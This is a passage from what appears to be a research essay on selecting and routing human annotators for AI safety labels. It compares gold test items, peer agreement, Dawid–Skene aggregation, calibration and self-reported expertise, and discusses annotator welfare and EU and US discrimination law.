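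If the pool of gold items is small, annotators may also learn to recognize and flag the repeated items, as *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* notes. A careless annotator with a list of the answers can then get a perfect score. Developers can keep replacing the items, but writing new ones is expensive. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes one remedy, "programmatic gold", in which software generates new test items from data known to be correct.

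Gold items work less well for matters of preference. When annotators choose the better of two chatbot answers, an annotator who disagrees with the reference label may be careless or may just have different taste. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) points out that this makes it hard for a company to tell whether an annotator is making a full effort.

### What past work shows

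Platforms such as Mechanical Turk record how often customers approved an annotator's work. *CDAS* (2012) compared these approval rates with annotators' measured accuracy on a Twitter task and found very different distributions, so it estimated accuracy from a sample of test items instead. A 95% approval rate can't be read as 95% accuracy, but approval rates might still rank annotators well, since a ranking depends only on the order.

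Hettiachchi, Van Berkel and colleagues (2020), in *CrowdCog*, found that workers' past records can be a useful filter. They gave four kinds of task to 574 people on Mechanical Turk. One condition was open to anybody, and another only to people with at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 95% approval rate. In a third, people took up to five short psychological tests, for example of working memory, and were assigned only to tasks on which a model predicted accuracy above 50%.

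| Task | Open to anyone | Past record | Psychological tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment | 58% | 82% | 83% |
| Counting cells | 58% | 72% | 73% |
| Identifying objects in paintings | 65% | 75% | 77% |
| Transcribing handwriting | 70% | 85% | 70% |

Across all four tasks, the past-record filter and the psychological tests did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Both did much better than open access on the first three tasks. The tests had no questions about sentiment or paintings, so they probably measured attention and effort in part. Filtering by approval record may work the same way, by excluding people who click through tasks without reading. Neither filter tests for subject knowledge, such as what a coded insult means.

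The selection was also severe, since only 63 of the 239 people who started the psychological tests got any task. Most of the others left after just two tests, so persistence may explain some of the gain. Still, three answers per question from people chosen by the tests were more accurate than nine from unselected people, at almost the same total cost ($48.31 versus $49.14). About two-thirds of the $48.31 paid for the tests, which a developer could reuse for later tasks.

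### Agreement with peers

Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, showed that a developer can often find accurate people without knowing any answers. Suppose that an annotator is right with probability a, a colleague is right with probability b, and their errors on yes-or-no items are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

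expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

If a first annotator has accuracy a and a second has accuracy a′, the second's expected agreement with a colleague of accuracy b exceeds the first's by (a′ − a)(2b − 1). When the colleague is right 80% of the time, 10 extra points of accuracy produce 6 extra points of agreement. If the colleague is right only half the time, expected agreement doesn't depend on the annotator's accuracy, and if the colleague is right less often than that, the more accurate annotator agrees less. The same reasoning applies to agreement with a whole pool if the other annotators are right more than half the time on average.

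Kurvers and colleagues tested this on four sets of judgments whose correct answers were known:

| Judges | Cases | Correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 101 radiologists | 155 mammograms | 0.56 |
| 40 dermatologists | 108 skin lesions | 0.83 |
| 90 forecasters | 94 political and economic events | 0.84 |
| 99 people | 1,000 pairs of cities, choosing the larger | 0.84 |

The forecasters came from the Good Judgment Project, where self-rated expertise had no correlation with accuracy. The table makes peer agreement look somewhat more predictive than it is, because each person's agreement and accuracy were calculated from the same answers. But when the researchers selected people by their agreement on some cases and scored them on others, they still did clearly better than average. About 20 to 30 judgments per person were enough for this selection to work.

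Agreement predicts accuracy because accurate people tend to give the same answers, while inaccurate people make different mistakes. There are signs of this in hate speech labeling too. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) had an expert relabel 120 German TikTok items without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert matched the majority label on 88.3% of the items, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other (average kappa of 0.65 versus 0.47), as we would expect if the expert was accurate.

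The method fails when many people make the same mistake. In Kurvers and colleagues' data, people who got a case right had higher agreement with others only if the majority also got it right. A group with special knowledge can therefore look worse than everyone else. Suppose ten annotators label 100 comments, 20 of which contain coded insults. All ten are right on 90% of the ordinary comments. Two know the code and are also right on 90% of the coded comments, but the other eight are right on 20% of them.

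| | Accuracy | Average agreement with the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Two who know the code | 90% | 72% |
| Eight who don't | 76% | 77% |

The pool's average accuracy is 79%, far above the 50% that the method needs, but errors on the coded comments are not independent. A developer who kept the annotators with the highest agreement would dismiss the best two. Calculating agreement separately for each topic wouldn't help, because those two would have even lower agreement on the coded comments alone.

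### One round of Dawid–Skene

Agreement also overrates annotators who always give the most common answer. The Dawid–Skene method, which Oyama and colleagues extended to include confidence, mostly avoids this by estimating two kinds of error for each person. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) developed the method for patient records, where observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. The method repeatedly updates the error rates, then the labels.

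Suppose four annotators mark ten comments as toxic (T) or harmless (H):

| Comment | Rosa | Tom | Vera | Uma | Starting chance of toxic | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | T | T | T | H | 75% | 97% |
| 3 | T | T | H | H | 50% | 74% |
| 4 | H | H | T | H | 25% | 4% |
| 5 | H | T | H | H | 25% | 10% |
| 6 to 10 | H | H | H | H | 0% | 0.4% |

Each comment's starting chance of being toxic is the share of annotators who chose "toxic". These chances add up to 2.5, so the method begins with an estimate of 2.5 toxic comments and 7.5 harmless ones.

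**Error rates.** Rosa marked comments 1, 2 and 3 as toxic. Their starting chances of being toxic add up to 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 2, so she caught an estimated 2 of the 2.5 toxic comments, or 80%. Their chances of being harmless add up to 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1, so she wrongly marked an estimated 1 of the 7.5 harmless comments, or 13%. The same calculation gives Tom 90% and 23%, and Vera 70% and 17%. Uma marked no comments as toxic, so both her rates are 0%.

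**New labels.** For comment 3, the odds of "toxic" start at 2.5 to 7.5, or 1/3. Each label then multiplies the odds by how much more likely that annotator is to give it to a toxic comment than to a harmless one:

- Rosa's "toxic": 0.80 / 0.133 = 6
- Tom's "toxic": 0.90 / 0.233 = 3.86
- Vera's "harmless": 0.30 / 0.833 = 0.36
- Uma's "harmless": 1 / 1 = 1

The odds are 1/3 × 6 × 3.86 × 0.36 × 1 = 2.78, or a probability of 74%. The vote on comment 3 was tied, but Uma labels every comment "harmless", so her label doesn't change the odds. Simple agreement rates would not have exposed her, because she agrees with the others 67% of the time on average, compared with 73% for Tom and Vera.

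The next round recalculates the error rates from the new probabilities, and Rosa's estimated catch rate rises from 80% to 95%. Toloka's *DawidSkene*, part of a free software library, performs the same two steps for any number of categories.

*Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) collected five human labels per task, scored the annotators' competence with a method called MACE, removed unreliable annotators and weighted the rest by competence. For labels from language models, it dropped the models that agreed least with the others. The two models with the highest agreement were both versions of Google's Gemini. They may have been the most accurate, but models from the same company may also agree because they share training data and so make the same mistakes.

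Dawid–Skene has the same weakness because it assumes that annotators' errors are independent given the true label. With the ten annotators above, it would probably treat the eight people's shared misreading of coded insults as strong evidence for the wrong label and estimate lower accuracy for the two who were right.

### Letting skill vary by item

An annotator can be good at one kind of content and poor at another, which a single pair of error rates can't express. Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Annotator Expertise*, therefore let each person's accuracy depend on the item. In a longer version, Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from multiple annotators with varying expertise*, set out the formula

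chance of a right label = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + γ)).

Here x lists the item's measurable features, w describes how each feature changes this annotator's accuracy, and γ sets the annotator's general level of accuracy. The model learns w and γ for every annotator while learning a classifier that predicts the true label from x. As in Dawid–Skene, it alternates between estimating the true labels and updating w, γ and the classifier.

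Suppose x has one feature, which is 1 if a comment contains gaming slang and 0 otherwise. Priya has γ = 0.5 and w = 2, so she is right on 62% of ordinary comments and 92% of those with slang. Karl has γ = 1.5 and w = −1, so he is right on 82% of ordinary comments and 62% of those with slang. If a tenth of the comments contain slang, Karl's overall accuracy is 80% and Priya's is 65%. A developer with only the overall figures would drop Priya, even though she is more accurate on slang. *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks* (Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues, 2019) describes this risk for "narrow experts" and extends the approach to text with more than two possible labels.

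When both annotators label a comment that contains slang, the model gives Priya's vote five times the weight of Karl's, because w·x + γ is 2.5 for her and 0.5 for him. The model can also calculate who is likely to be right before anyone labels a new comment, so a developer could send the comment to that person. The developer would use past labels to learn where to send comments, without asking annotators what they know.

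Yan and colleagues tried this on 220 heart ultrasounds that five cardiologists had labeled. A classifier trained on labels from the cardiologist the model picked as best for each case did better than one trained on labels from randomly picked cardiologists. However, there was no independent diagnosis, so the researchers used the majority vote of the same five cardiologists as the reference label. The model may therefore have learned who was most likely to agree with the majority. A second test used 75 suspicious regions in breast images that three radiologists had labeled, with biopsy results as the reference. The model did better than each radiologist and the simpler methods. This is better evidence, but it comes from very few cases.

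The researchers also added fake annotators to several datasets. The model handled fake annotators who answered at random, even when they outnumbered the real ones three to one. But when the fake annotators consistently gave wrong answers and were as numerous as the good annotators, its performance generally fell to chance. People who sincerely share a misconception would have the same effect on the items it concerns. The model also can't learn who understands coded insults if no feature identifies those insults.

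### How far to trust a combined label

These methods also produce a probability for each label, which a developer might use to decide what to recheck. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, tested these probabilities on 39 datasets with human labels, including toxicity data. The table shows the average calibration errors:

| Method | Typical mistake | Calibration error | After adjustment |
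|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Too unsure | 12.0% | 10.6% |
| Dawid–Skene | Too sure | 13.6% | 5.9% |
| GLAD, which also estimates item difficulty | Too sure | 13.7% | 6.1% |
| CrowdFM, a neural network | Too sure | 12.5% | 4.3% |

Majority vote is underconfident if the vote share is used as the probability that the label is right. If five independent annotators are each 80% accurate and toxic and harmless comments are equally common, a four-to-one vote is right about 98% of the time, but the vote share is only 80%. Singer and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, a very large crowd's vote shares are well calibrated only if the annotators' average accuracy is perfect. Dawid–Skene is probably overconfident because real annotators share some mistakes, so five matching labels are weaker evidence than five independent ones would be.

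The adjustment, called temperature scaling, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With T = 2, the 97% for comments 1 and 2 above would fall to 85%, so a developer who rechecks everything below 90% would now recheck both. Temperature scaling leaves the most probable label unchanged, so it can't correct a wrong label. Choosing T requires items with known labels, so even a developer who uses Dawid–Skene to avoid writing gold items still needs some gold items to know how far to trust the results.

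Singer and colleagues reduced majority vote's error from 10.6% to 8.5% by averaging its probabilities with Dawid–Skene's before the adjustment. One method's probabilities are underconfident and the other's are overconfident, so their errors partly cancel.

### A language model as the reference

A developer without gold items could instead compare annotators' labels with those of a strong language model. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) notes that gold labels are often unavailable because of privacy and cost, and cites work that infers quality from how stable or confident a language model's outputs are. Direct evidence on choosing human annotators by their agreement with a model is hard to find, but Kurvers and colleagues' formula gives the expected result if the model's errors are independent of the annotators'.

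Suppose the model is 90% accurate, and annotators average 80% with a spread of 8 points. Agreement with the model on 20 items has a validity of about 0.55, compared with 0.67 for 20 gold items. About 38 items labeled by the model are as informative as 20 gold items. The model can label everything cheaply, so a developer could compare each annotator with the model on hundreds of items and reach a validity above 0.9.

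The screen's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent. If the model and most annotators miss the same coded insults, an annotator who also misses them will have a higher agreement score. Every label that correctly flags something the model missed lowers an annotator's score, even though developers most want annotators who notice such things when the content is difficult.

Annotators can also paste items into a chatbot, a problem that *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) addresses. Someone who copies the same model's answers will agree with it 100% of the time. Their labels would be 90% accurate, which is better than average, but the developer would be paying for labels it already has. Very high agreement is therefore suspicious. The screen is safer for finding people who label at random, who should agree with the model about 50% of the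 time when there are two possible labels.

### Adding a self-rating to a test score

Once a developer has test scores, self-ratings can add only what the test missed. Suppose the self-rating has a validity of 0.29 and its errors are unrelated to luck on the test. Combining the two in the best proportions then works like a slightly longer test. With a spread of 8 points, the self-rating adds 2.2 gold items:

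| Gold items | Validity of test alone | Validity with self-rating | Extra gain from hiring the top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.7 points |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.2 points |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Less than 0.1 points |

Adding self-ratings to a test score has little benefit unless the test is very short, and the benefit disappears if candidates inflate their ratings to get the job. Rutchick and colleagues analyzed the top quiz scorers and the top self-raters separately, so their results don't show whether self-ratings help distinguish people with the same quiz score. Gadiraju's selection method did improve on test scores alone, but it rewarded accurate self-estimates rather than high ones.

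A narrower self-report could add more to the test if it covers a skill the test leaves out. If a test has no items in Moroccan Arabic, a candidate's statement that they grew up speaking it is the only information the developer has about that skill. Twenty gold items in the dialect would largely replace that statement, if the developer can find someone to write them.

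## Should AI developers route content by self-report?

A developer who can't test for Moroccan Arabic has to trust annotators who say they speak it. Whether to rely on self-report is less obvious when a test is possible but expensive, or when the developer wants to know how a group sees the content. Routing content to particular annotators instead of assigning it at random also affects what they earn and what they have to read all day.

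### What developers and suppliers disclose

AI laboratories publish little about how they choose annotators. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 has a short section on crowd workers, who compare model answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behavior from the model. The section covers fair pay and wellness standards but not how workers qualify for safety work.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practiced in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped with the mental health work, for example by writing ideal answers or rating the safety of the model's answers. The post doesn't explain how OpenAI chose them or whether it tested their ratings before relying on them.

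*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of openness, and the average was about 41. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing the data, labor and computing behind their models. Three indicators cover where newly commissioned human data came from, what instructions annotators got, and how the developer paid and protected them. Stanford CRFM gives Anthropic no points on any of the three in its *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the detailed scoring for Claude 4, though it acknowledges that the company has published wellbeing standards. Even full marks wouldn't show whether annotators' qualifications predicted their accuracy, because none of the three indicators covers qualifications.

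Academic papers also omit information about annotators. In the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, papers reported annotators' language proficiency for only 24% of tasks, and studies that evaluated models disclosed less about their annotators than studies that created datasets.

Suppliers of annotators now advertise verification. Prolific's *The right expertise, when your project needs it* says the company checks professional claims against independent sources and official registers. Denison (2026), in *How verified doctors are bringing expert judgment to the heart of healthcare AI*, adds that Prolific has more than 20,000 health professionals with checked credentials, and that clinicians "can also be assessed" on how well they judge AI models. This is a clear improvement on unverified profiles, but Prolific's evidence of quality is customer approval. In one eight-month project with 20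 clinicians, the customer approved 465 submissions and rejected none. A customer who needs clinicians to judge medical answers may not be able to tell which of their judgments are wrong, so approval doesn't establish accuracy.

Customers for data work have often used rough substitutes for skill. Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Problems with Proxies*, interviewed 52 people who had commissioned data work, mostly on Mechanical Turk, in late 2022 and early 2023. The cutoffs they set for annotators' past work ranged from 50 to 1,000 completed tasks. One interviewee looked for annotators from particular countries by posting tasks during those countries' working hours, then guessed from people's writing whether they had the right "ethnic background".

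Some recent safety benchmarks combine annotators' stated background with a test or a language assignment. *SafeTutors* (2026), which tests AI tutors, recruited 24 annotators through Prolific and invited only those who passed a screening phase to the main task. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark for several regions, divided its 12 annotators in India equally among Tamil, Hindi and Indian English. They could report low confidence by marking an answer "unsure" instead of "safe" or "unsafe".

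### What a question can do before a test exists

Asking annotators about their expertise takes little time or money, and a developer can do it before anyone has labeled anything. If violence breaks out in a city whose slang the developer doesn't know, the developer can look for annotators from that city the same day, while gold items might take weeks to write and check. Random assignment would rarely reach these annotators. If 1% of a pool knows the slang, there is only about a 5% chance that five randomly chosen annotators will include someone who does.

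A specific question can also greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose 10% of a pool grew up speaking Moroccan Arabic, and 60% of them would pass a 20-item test, compared with 2% of everyone else. If the developer tests the entire pool, it needs about 256 gold answers for each person who passes. If it tests only people who say they grew up with the dialect, it needs about 33, provided people answer the question honestly. The developer would miss the 23% of potential passers who didn't grow up with it.

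A general self-rating saves far less testing. Testing everyone takes 100 gold answers for each candidate found who scores in the top fifth of the pool. If the correlation is the typical 0.29, testing only people with above-median self-ratings reduces this to about 76, but leaves about a third of the top-fifth candidates untested.

Self-reports also let annotators avoid material they don't want to see. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of harmful AI-generated images, recruited only people who had told Prolific they were willing to take part in studies with such content. No test could replace that question, because annotators know best what they are willing to see.

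### What goes wrong when self-report decides

These advantages don't justify using self-reports as the only qualification, because self-ratings predict accuracy only weakly and many people make false claims to get work.

Routing can also give labels more authority than they deserve. OpenAI reported that expert clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from its new model than from GPT-4o. The word "expert" may lead readers to treat those judgments as settled, although the clinicians often disagreed with each other. If annotators only called themselves experts, the label "expert-annotated" is even more misleading, and users of the dataset may stop looking for errors.

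Full routing also prevents a developer from collecting the evidence needed to judge it. Suppose self-described experts get all the comments with gaming slang and label 75% of them correctly, while everyone else gets the remaining comments and labels 90% correctly. The experts look worse, but slang is harder to label. Routing helps a lot if the others would have labeled 60% of the slang comments correctly, but does harm if they would have labeled 80% correctly. The developer can't tell which is true because the others never labeled any slang.

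An experiment on hate speech suggests that selecting annotators by background may change harm ratings less than developers expect. For *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) recruited 52 people whose Prolific profiles showed relevant experience, such as migrants for posts about immigration, and 52 people whose profiles didn't. Each rated how harmful ten deliberately ambiguous posts were. The first group found the posts more relevant to their own lives (3.38 versus 2.97 on a five-point scale), but the groups' harm ratings didn't differ significantly. With 52 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

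Before labeling, 60 of the 104 annotators had a short conversation with a chatbot about their own experiences. They rated the posts as more harmful than the other 44 did (3.12 versus 2.78) and agreed with each other less. This may mean that people use what they know only when something reminds them of it, or that they guessed from the conversation what the researchers wanted. The posts had no reference labels, so neither comparison shows which group was more accurate.

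The profile categories were also crude. For posts about gender and sexuality, a straight woman and a gay man both counted as having relevant experience. In *Whose View of Safety?*, the "East Asian" group included people who had selected "Middle Eastern" on Prolific. A developer who routes content by these categories may send it to people who know no more about it than anyone else, even if everyone answers honestly.

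### Exposure to abuse

Routing abusive content by identity means that the people it targets have to read more of it. Suppose a team of 200 annotators, 20 of them Black, has to label 5,000 racist comments about Black people, once each. Under random assignment, each annotator reads 25 comments. If only Black annotators get these comments, each of them reads 250. Each member's load is multiplied by one divided by the group's share of the team, so the smallest groups have the largest increase.

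Even asking people to draw on their experience can burden them. Several participants in Munir and colleagues' study disclosed discrimination, religious hostility or insecure immigration status. The researchers concluded that anyone who uses their method at scale should account for the emotional labor it requires of annotators.

Consent helps only if annotators know what they are agreeing to. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) observes that researchers have paid far less attention to how developers communicate the risks of the work to annotators than to the risks themselves. A Muslim annotator who sees only the warning "sensitive content" can't tell from it that most of the day's work will be labeling abuse of Muslims. *Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explores co-designing better warnings.

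Letting people decline can also skew the results, because the group members who find the abuse most upsetting will probably decline most often. The average rating from those who remain may then understate how offensive the group finds it. Developers should still let people decline, but they should record how many did and not present the remaining ratings as the view of the whole group.

### Privacy and discrimination law

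The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats many of these self-reports as especially sensitive. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if annotators lose work by refusing. Article 5 also limits developers to the data they need for a stated purpose.

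Deleting the original answer may not be enough. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that data count as sensitive even if they reveal sexual orientation only indirectly. A work log showing that certain annotators receive all the comments about gay people could reveal those annotators' orientation in this way.

Routing medical content often doesn't require sensitive data such as an annotator's religion or illnesses. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of false statements in medical AI answers, used a pool of general practitioners as annotators but collected no demographic information about them. A license number is personal data, but it doesn't normally reveal the holder's religion or illnesses.

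Anti-discrimination law raises a separate problem. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from refusing to hire people, or classifying employees in ways that limit their opportunities, because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It has a narrow exception for traits that a job requires, but not for race. The Americans with Disabilities Act generally bars employers from asking applicants about disabilities before making a job offer, so an employer couldn't screen applicants by asking whether they have depression.

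Many annotators are contractors, whom Title VII doesn't protect. But section 1981 of Title 42 of the US Code forbids racial discrimination in contracts, including contracts with freelancers. In *Ferrill v. The Parker Group* (1999), a federal appeals court applied this law to a telemarketing company that had assigned Black employees to call Black voters and white employees to call white voters. The court held the company liable for intentional discrimination without requiring proof of racial hostility. A developer who assigns anti-Black content to Black annotators because of their race would face a similar argument.

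EU law is more permissive. Directives 2000/43 and 2000/78 allow a difference in treatment based on a trait if the trait is a "genuine and determining occupational requirement" and the requirement is proportionate. A developer who only wants annotators who know a community's slang would probably struggle to meet that standard, since a test measures that knowledge directly. The developer would have a stronger argument if the purpose were to learn what members of the group think.

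The safest approach under both systems is to select annotators for skills instead of traits. Asking whether someone can read Moroccan Arabic is easier to defend than asking whether they are Moroccan, and it is closer to what the developer needs to know.

### Four ways to assign each kind of content

The best policy depends on the content and on which standard makes a label accurate.

| Policy | Toxic content | Medical content | Identity-related content |
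|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Good enough for obvious abuse in a common language. Most annotators will miss coded insults and unfamiliar dialects. | Suitable for tone and format. Unsafe for drug doses, because most people lack the knowledge. | Useful for comparing groups if the pool is large. Small groups get outvoted if the developer combines the ratings. |
| Self-report alone | A stopgap when no test exists. Knowing a dialect doesn't mean knowing the policy. | Poor. Impostors may outnumber real professionals, and real ones vary in accuracy. | Suitable for surveying a group's opinion. It doesn't show that members label more accurately. |
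| Self-report, then test | **Best for rare dialects and slang.** The question finds candidates cheaply and the test checks them. | **Best for specialist advice.** A license check and a test cover different weaknesses. | **Best for community knowledge,** such as drag slang. The test should have documented answers, not the developer's opinions. |
| Test alone | **Best for ordinary content,** where many people can pass. | **Best for visual patterns** that people can learn from examples. A short test covers too little of medicine for general advice. | **Best for applying a written policy.** It may reject people who notice harms that the gold labels miss. |

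Asking annotators whether they have the necessary skill, then testing those who say yes, is the best approach when the skill is rare. When it is common, asking first avoids few tests and excludes some good annotators, so the developer should test everyone.

### An example with 10,000 items

Suppose a developer has 300 annotators and 10,000 items to label: 2,000 comments in Moroccan Arabic, 2,000 chatbot answers about medicines, 2,000 comments about gay people and 4,000 ordinary comments. The ordinary comments go to anyone who passes a general test.

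1. **Ask specific questions.** Before describing any of the jobs, the developer asks which languages and dialects people spoke at home as children, and which professional licenses they hold. Thirty people name Moroccan Arabic.

2. **Test by category.** Those 30 label 20 gold comments in Moroccan Arabic under the developer's policy, and 18 pass. The developer also tests a random sample of Arabic speakers who named other dialects. If many of them pass, the question was too narrow. People with a pharmacy or medical license take a supervised test on medicines after the developer has checked the license.

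3. **Route four-fifths of the specialized items.** For Moroccan Arabic, 1,600 comments go to people who passed the test. The other 400 go to randomly chosen Arabic speakers who have agreed to read abusive content. The developer divides the answers about medicines in the same way, between qualified professionals and the general pool.

4. **Check the random fifth.** Someone who passed the test also labels each of those 400 items, so a dangerous medical answer never depends on a random annotator alone. Where the two labels differ, a third expert decides which is right without knowing who gave which.

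The last step shows whether routing works. Suppose the two labels differ on 100 of the 400 Moroccan comments, and the third expert sides with the tested annotator on 70 of them. When two people agree on a yes-or-no label, they are both right or both wrong, so only the disagreements affect the difference in their accuracy. The tested annotators are therefore (70 − 30) / 400 = 10 percentage points more accurate, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The margin would be somewhat larger if a few annotators supplied most of the labels. If the difference were close to zero, the developer could stop routing and save the money.

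The comments about gay people need two separate records, one of policy labels and one of how demeaning annotators find the comments. Anyone who has passed a test on the written policy can supply the labels. For the second record, the developer invites all 300 annotators to rate a sample of 200 comments. The developer also asks an optional question about sexual orientation, which has no effect on anyone's work, and uses the answers to calculate a separate average rating for gay annotators.

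Suppose 15 of 21 gay annotators (71%, with a margin of error of about 19 points) call a comment demeaning, but the policy label is "allowed". A rating isn't an error merely because it differs from the policy. The developer should keep both results, because combining them in a majority vote would hide the conflict. The people who write the policy can then decide whether to change the rule.

The developer should also limit how many abusive items each annotator sees per day, and let annotators skip them without losing pay or future work. If the 18 people who passed the Moroccan Arabic test can't finish the work within that limit, the developer should recruit more people instead of raising the limit.

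### The experiment that nobody has published

The developer in the example would learn whether tested annotators do better. A more general experiment could show whether self-reports predict the accuracy of safety labels. Researchers would collect the self-reports first, assign items at random and score each annotator separately on toxic, medical and identity-related content.

The number of annotators depends on the correlation the researchers want to detect. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a real correlation at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number is

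n = (2.80 / artanh(r))² + 3,

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. About 194 annotators are enough for a correlation of 0.20, and 91 for the typical 0.29.

These figures apply to the observed correlation, which is lower than the true one because the accuracy scores are noisy. Suppose self-ratings correlate at 0.29 with true accuracy, which averages 80% with a standard deviation of 8 points. With 20 items per category, the observed correlation would be about 0.19, and the study would need about 206 annotators. With 100 items, it would need about 113. The shorter test would still require fewer labels per category (about 4,100 instead of 11,300), so it may be cheaper if recruiting annotators doesn't cost much.

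Testing many self-reports at once would require a larger sample. Five self-reports and three kinds of content give 15 correlations. If none of them were real and the tests were independent, at least one would still look significant 54% of the time. A strict correction for this raises the sample needed to detect a correlation of 0.20 from 194 to about 350. Alternatively, the researchers could register one main prediction in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

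A correlation with overall accuracy wouldn't be enough to justify routing. Suppose people who claim to know gaming slang produce either of these results:

| | Slang comments | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| People who don't claim to know slang | 74% | 86% |
| Claimants, if they are better at everything | 82% | 94% |
| Claimants, if they know slang | 84% | 86% |

In the middle row, annotators who claim expertise are eight points more accurate on both kinds of comments, so the developer should hire more of them but would gain nothing by routing slang to them. In the bottom row, their advantage is ten points on slang and zero elsewhere, so routing would help. Random assignment makes this comparison possible because every annotator labels both kinds.

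The reference labels should match the standard for each category. People who write the policy could label the toxic comments, and physicians could check medical answers against clinical guidelines. For identity-related content, researchers could use the average ratings of a separate, large sample of group members. They should also score comments whose coded meaning is documented, to separate knowledge from viewpoint.

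To test whether incentives make self-reports less predictive, the researchers could tell a random half of the annotators that their self-reports will help determine who gets further paid work, and then keep that promise. If self-reports predict accuracy only in the other half, developers can't rely on them for hiring. The sample should come from applicants whom nobody has screened yet, to avoid range restriction. Annotators should be free to skip harmful items, but the researchers would have to report skips alongside accuracy, so that people who avoid the hard items don't appear to be the best annotators.

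Developers who already ask applicants about their expertise and test them could do much of the research on whether self-reports predict accuracy without recruiting anyone else. They would need to ask about expertise before the test, keep the answers of applicants who fail as well as those who pass, and publish the correlation between self-reported expertise and test scores.
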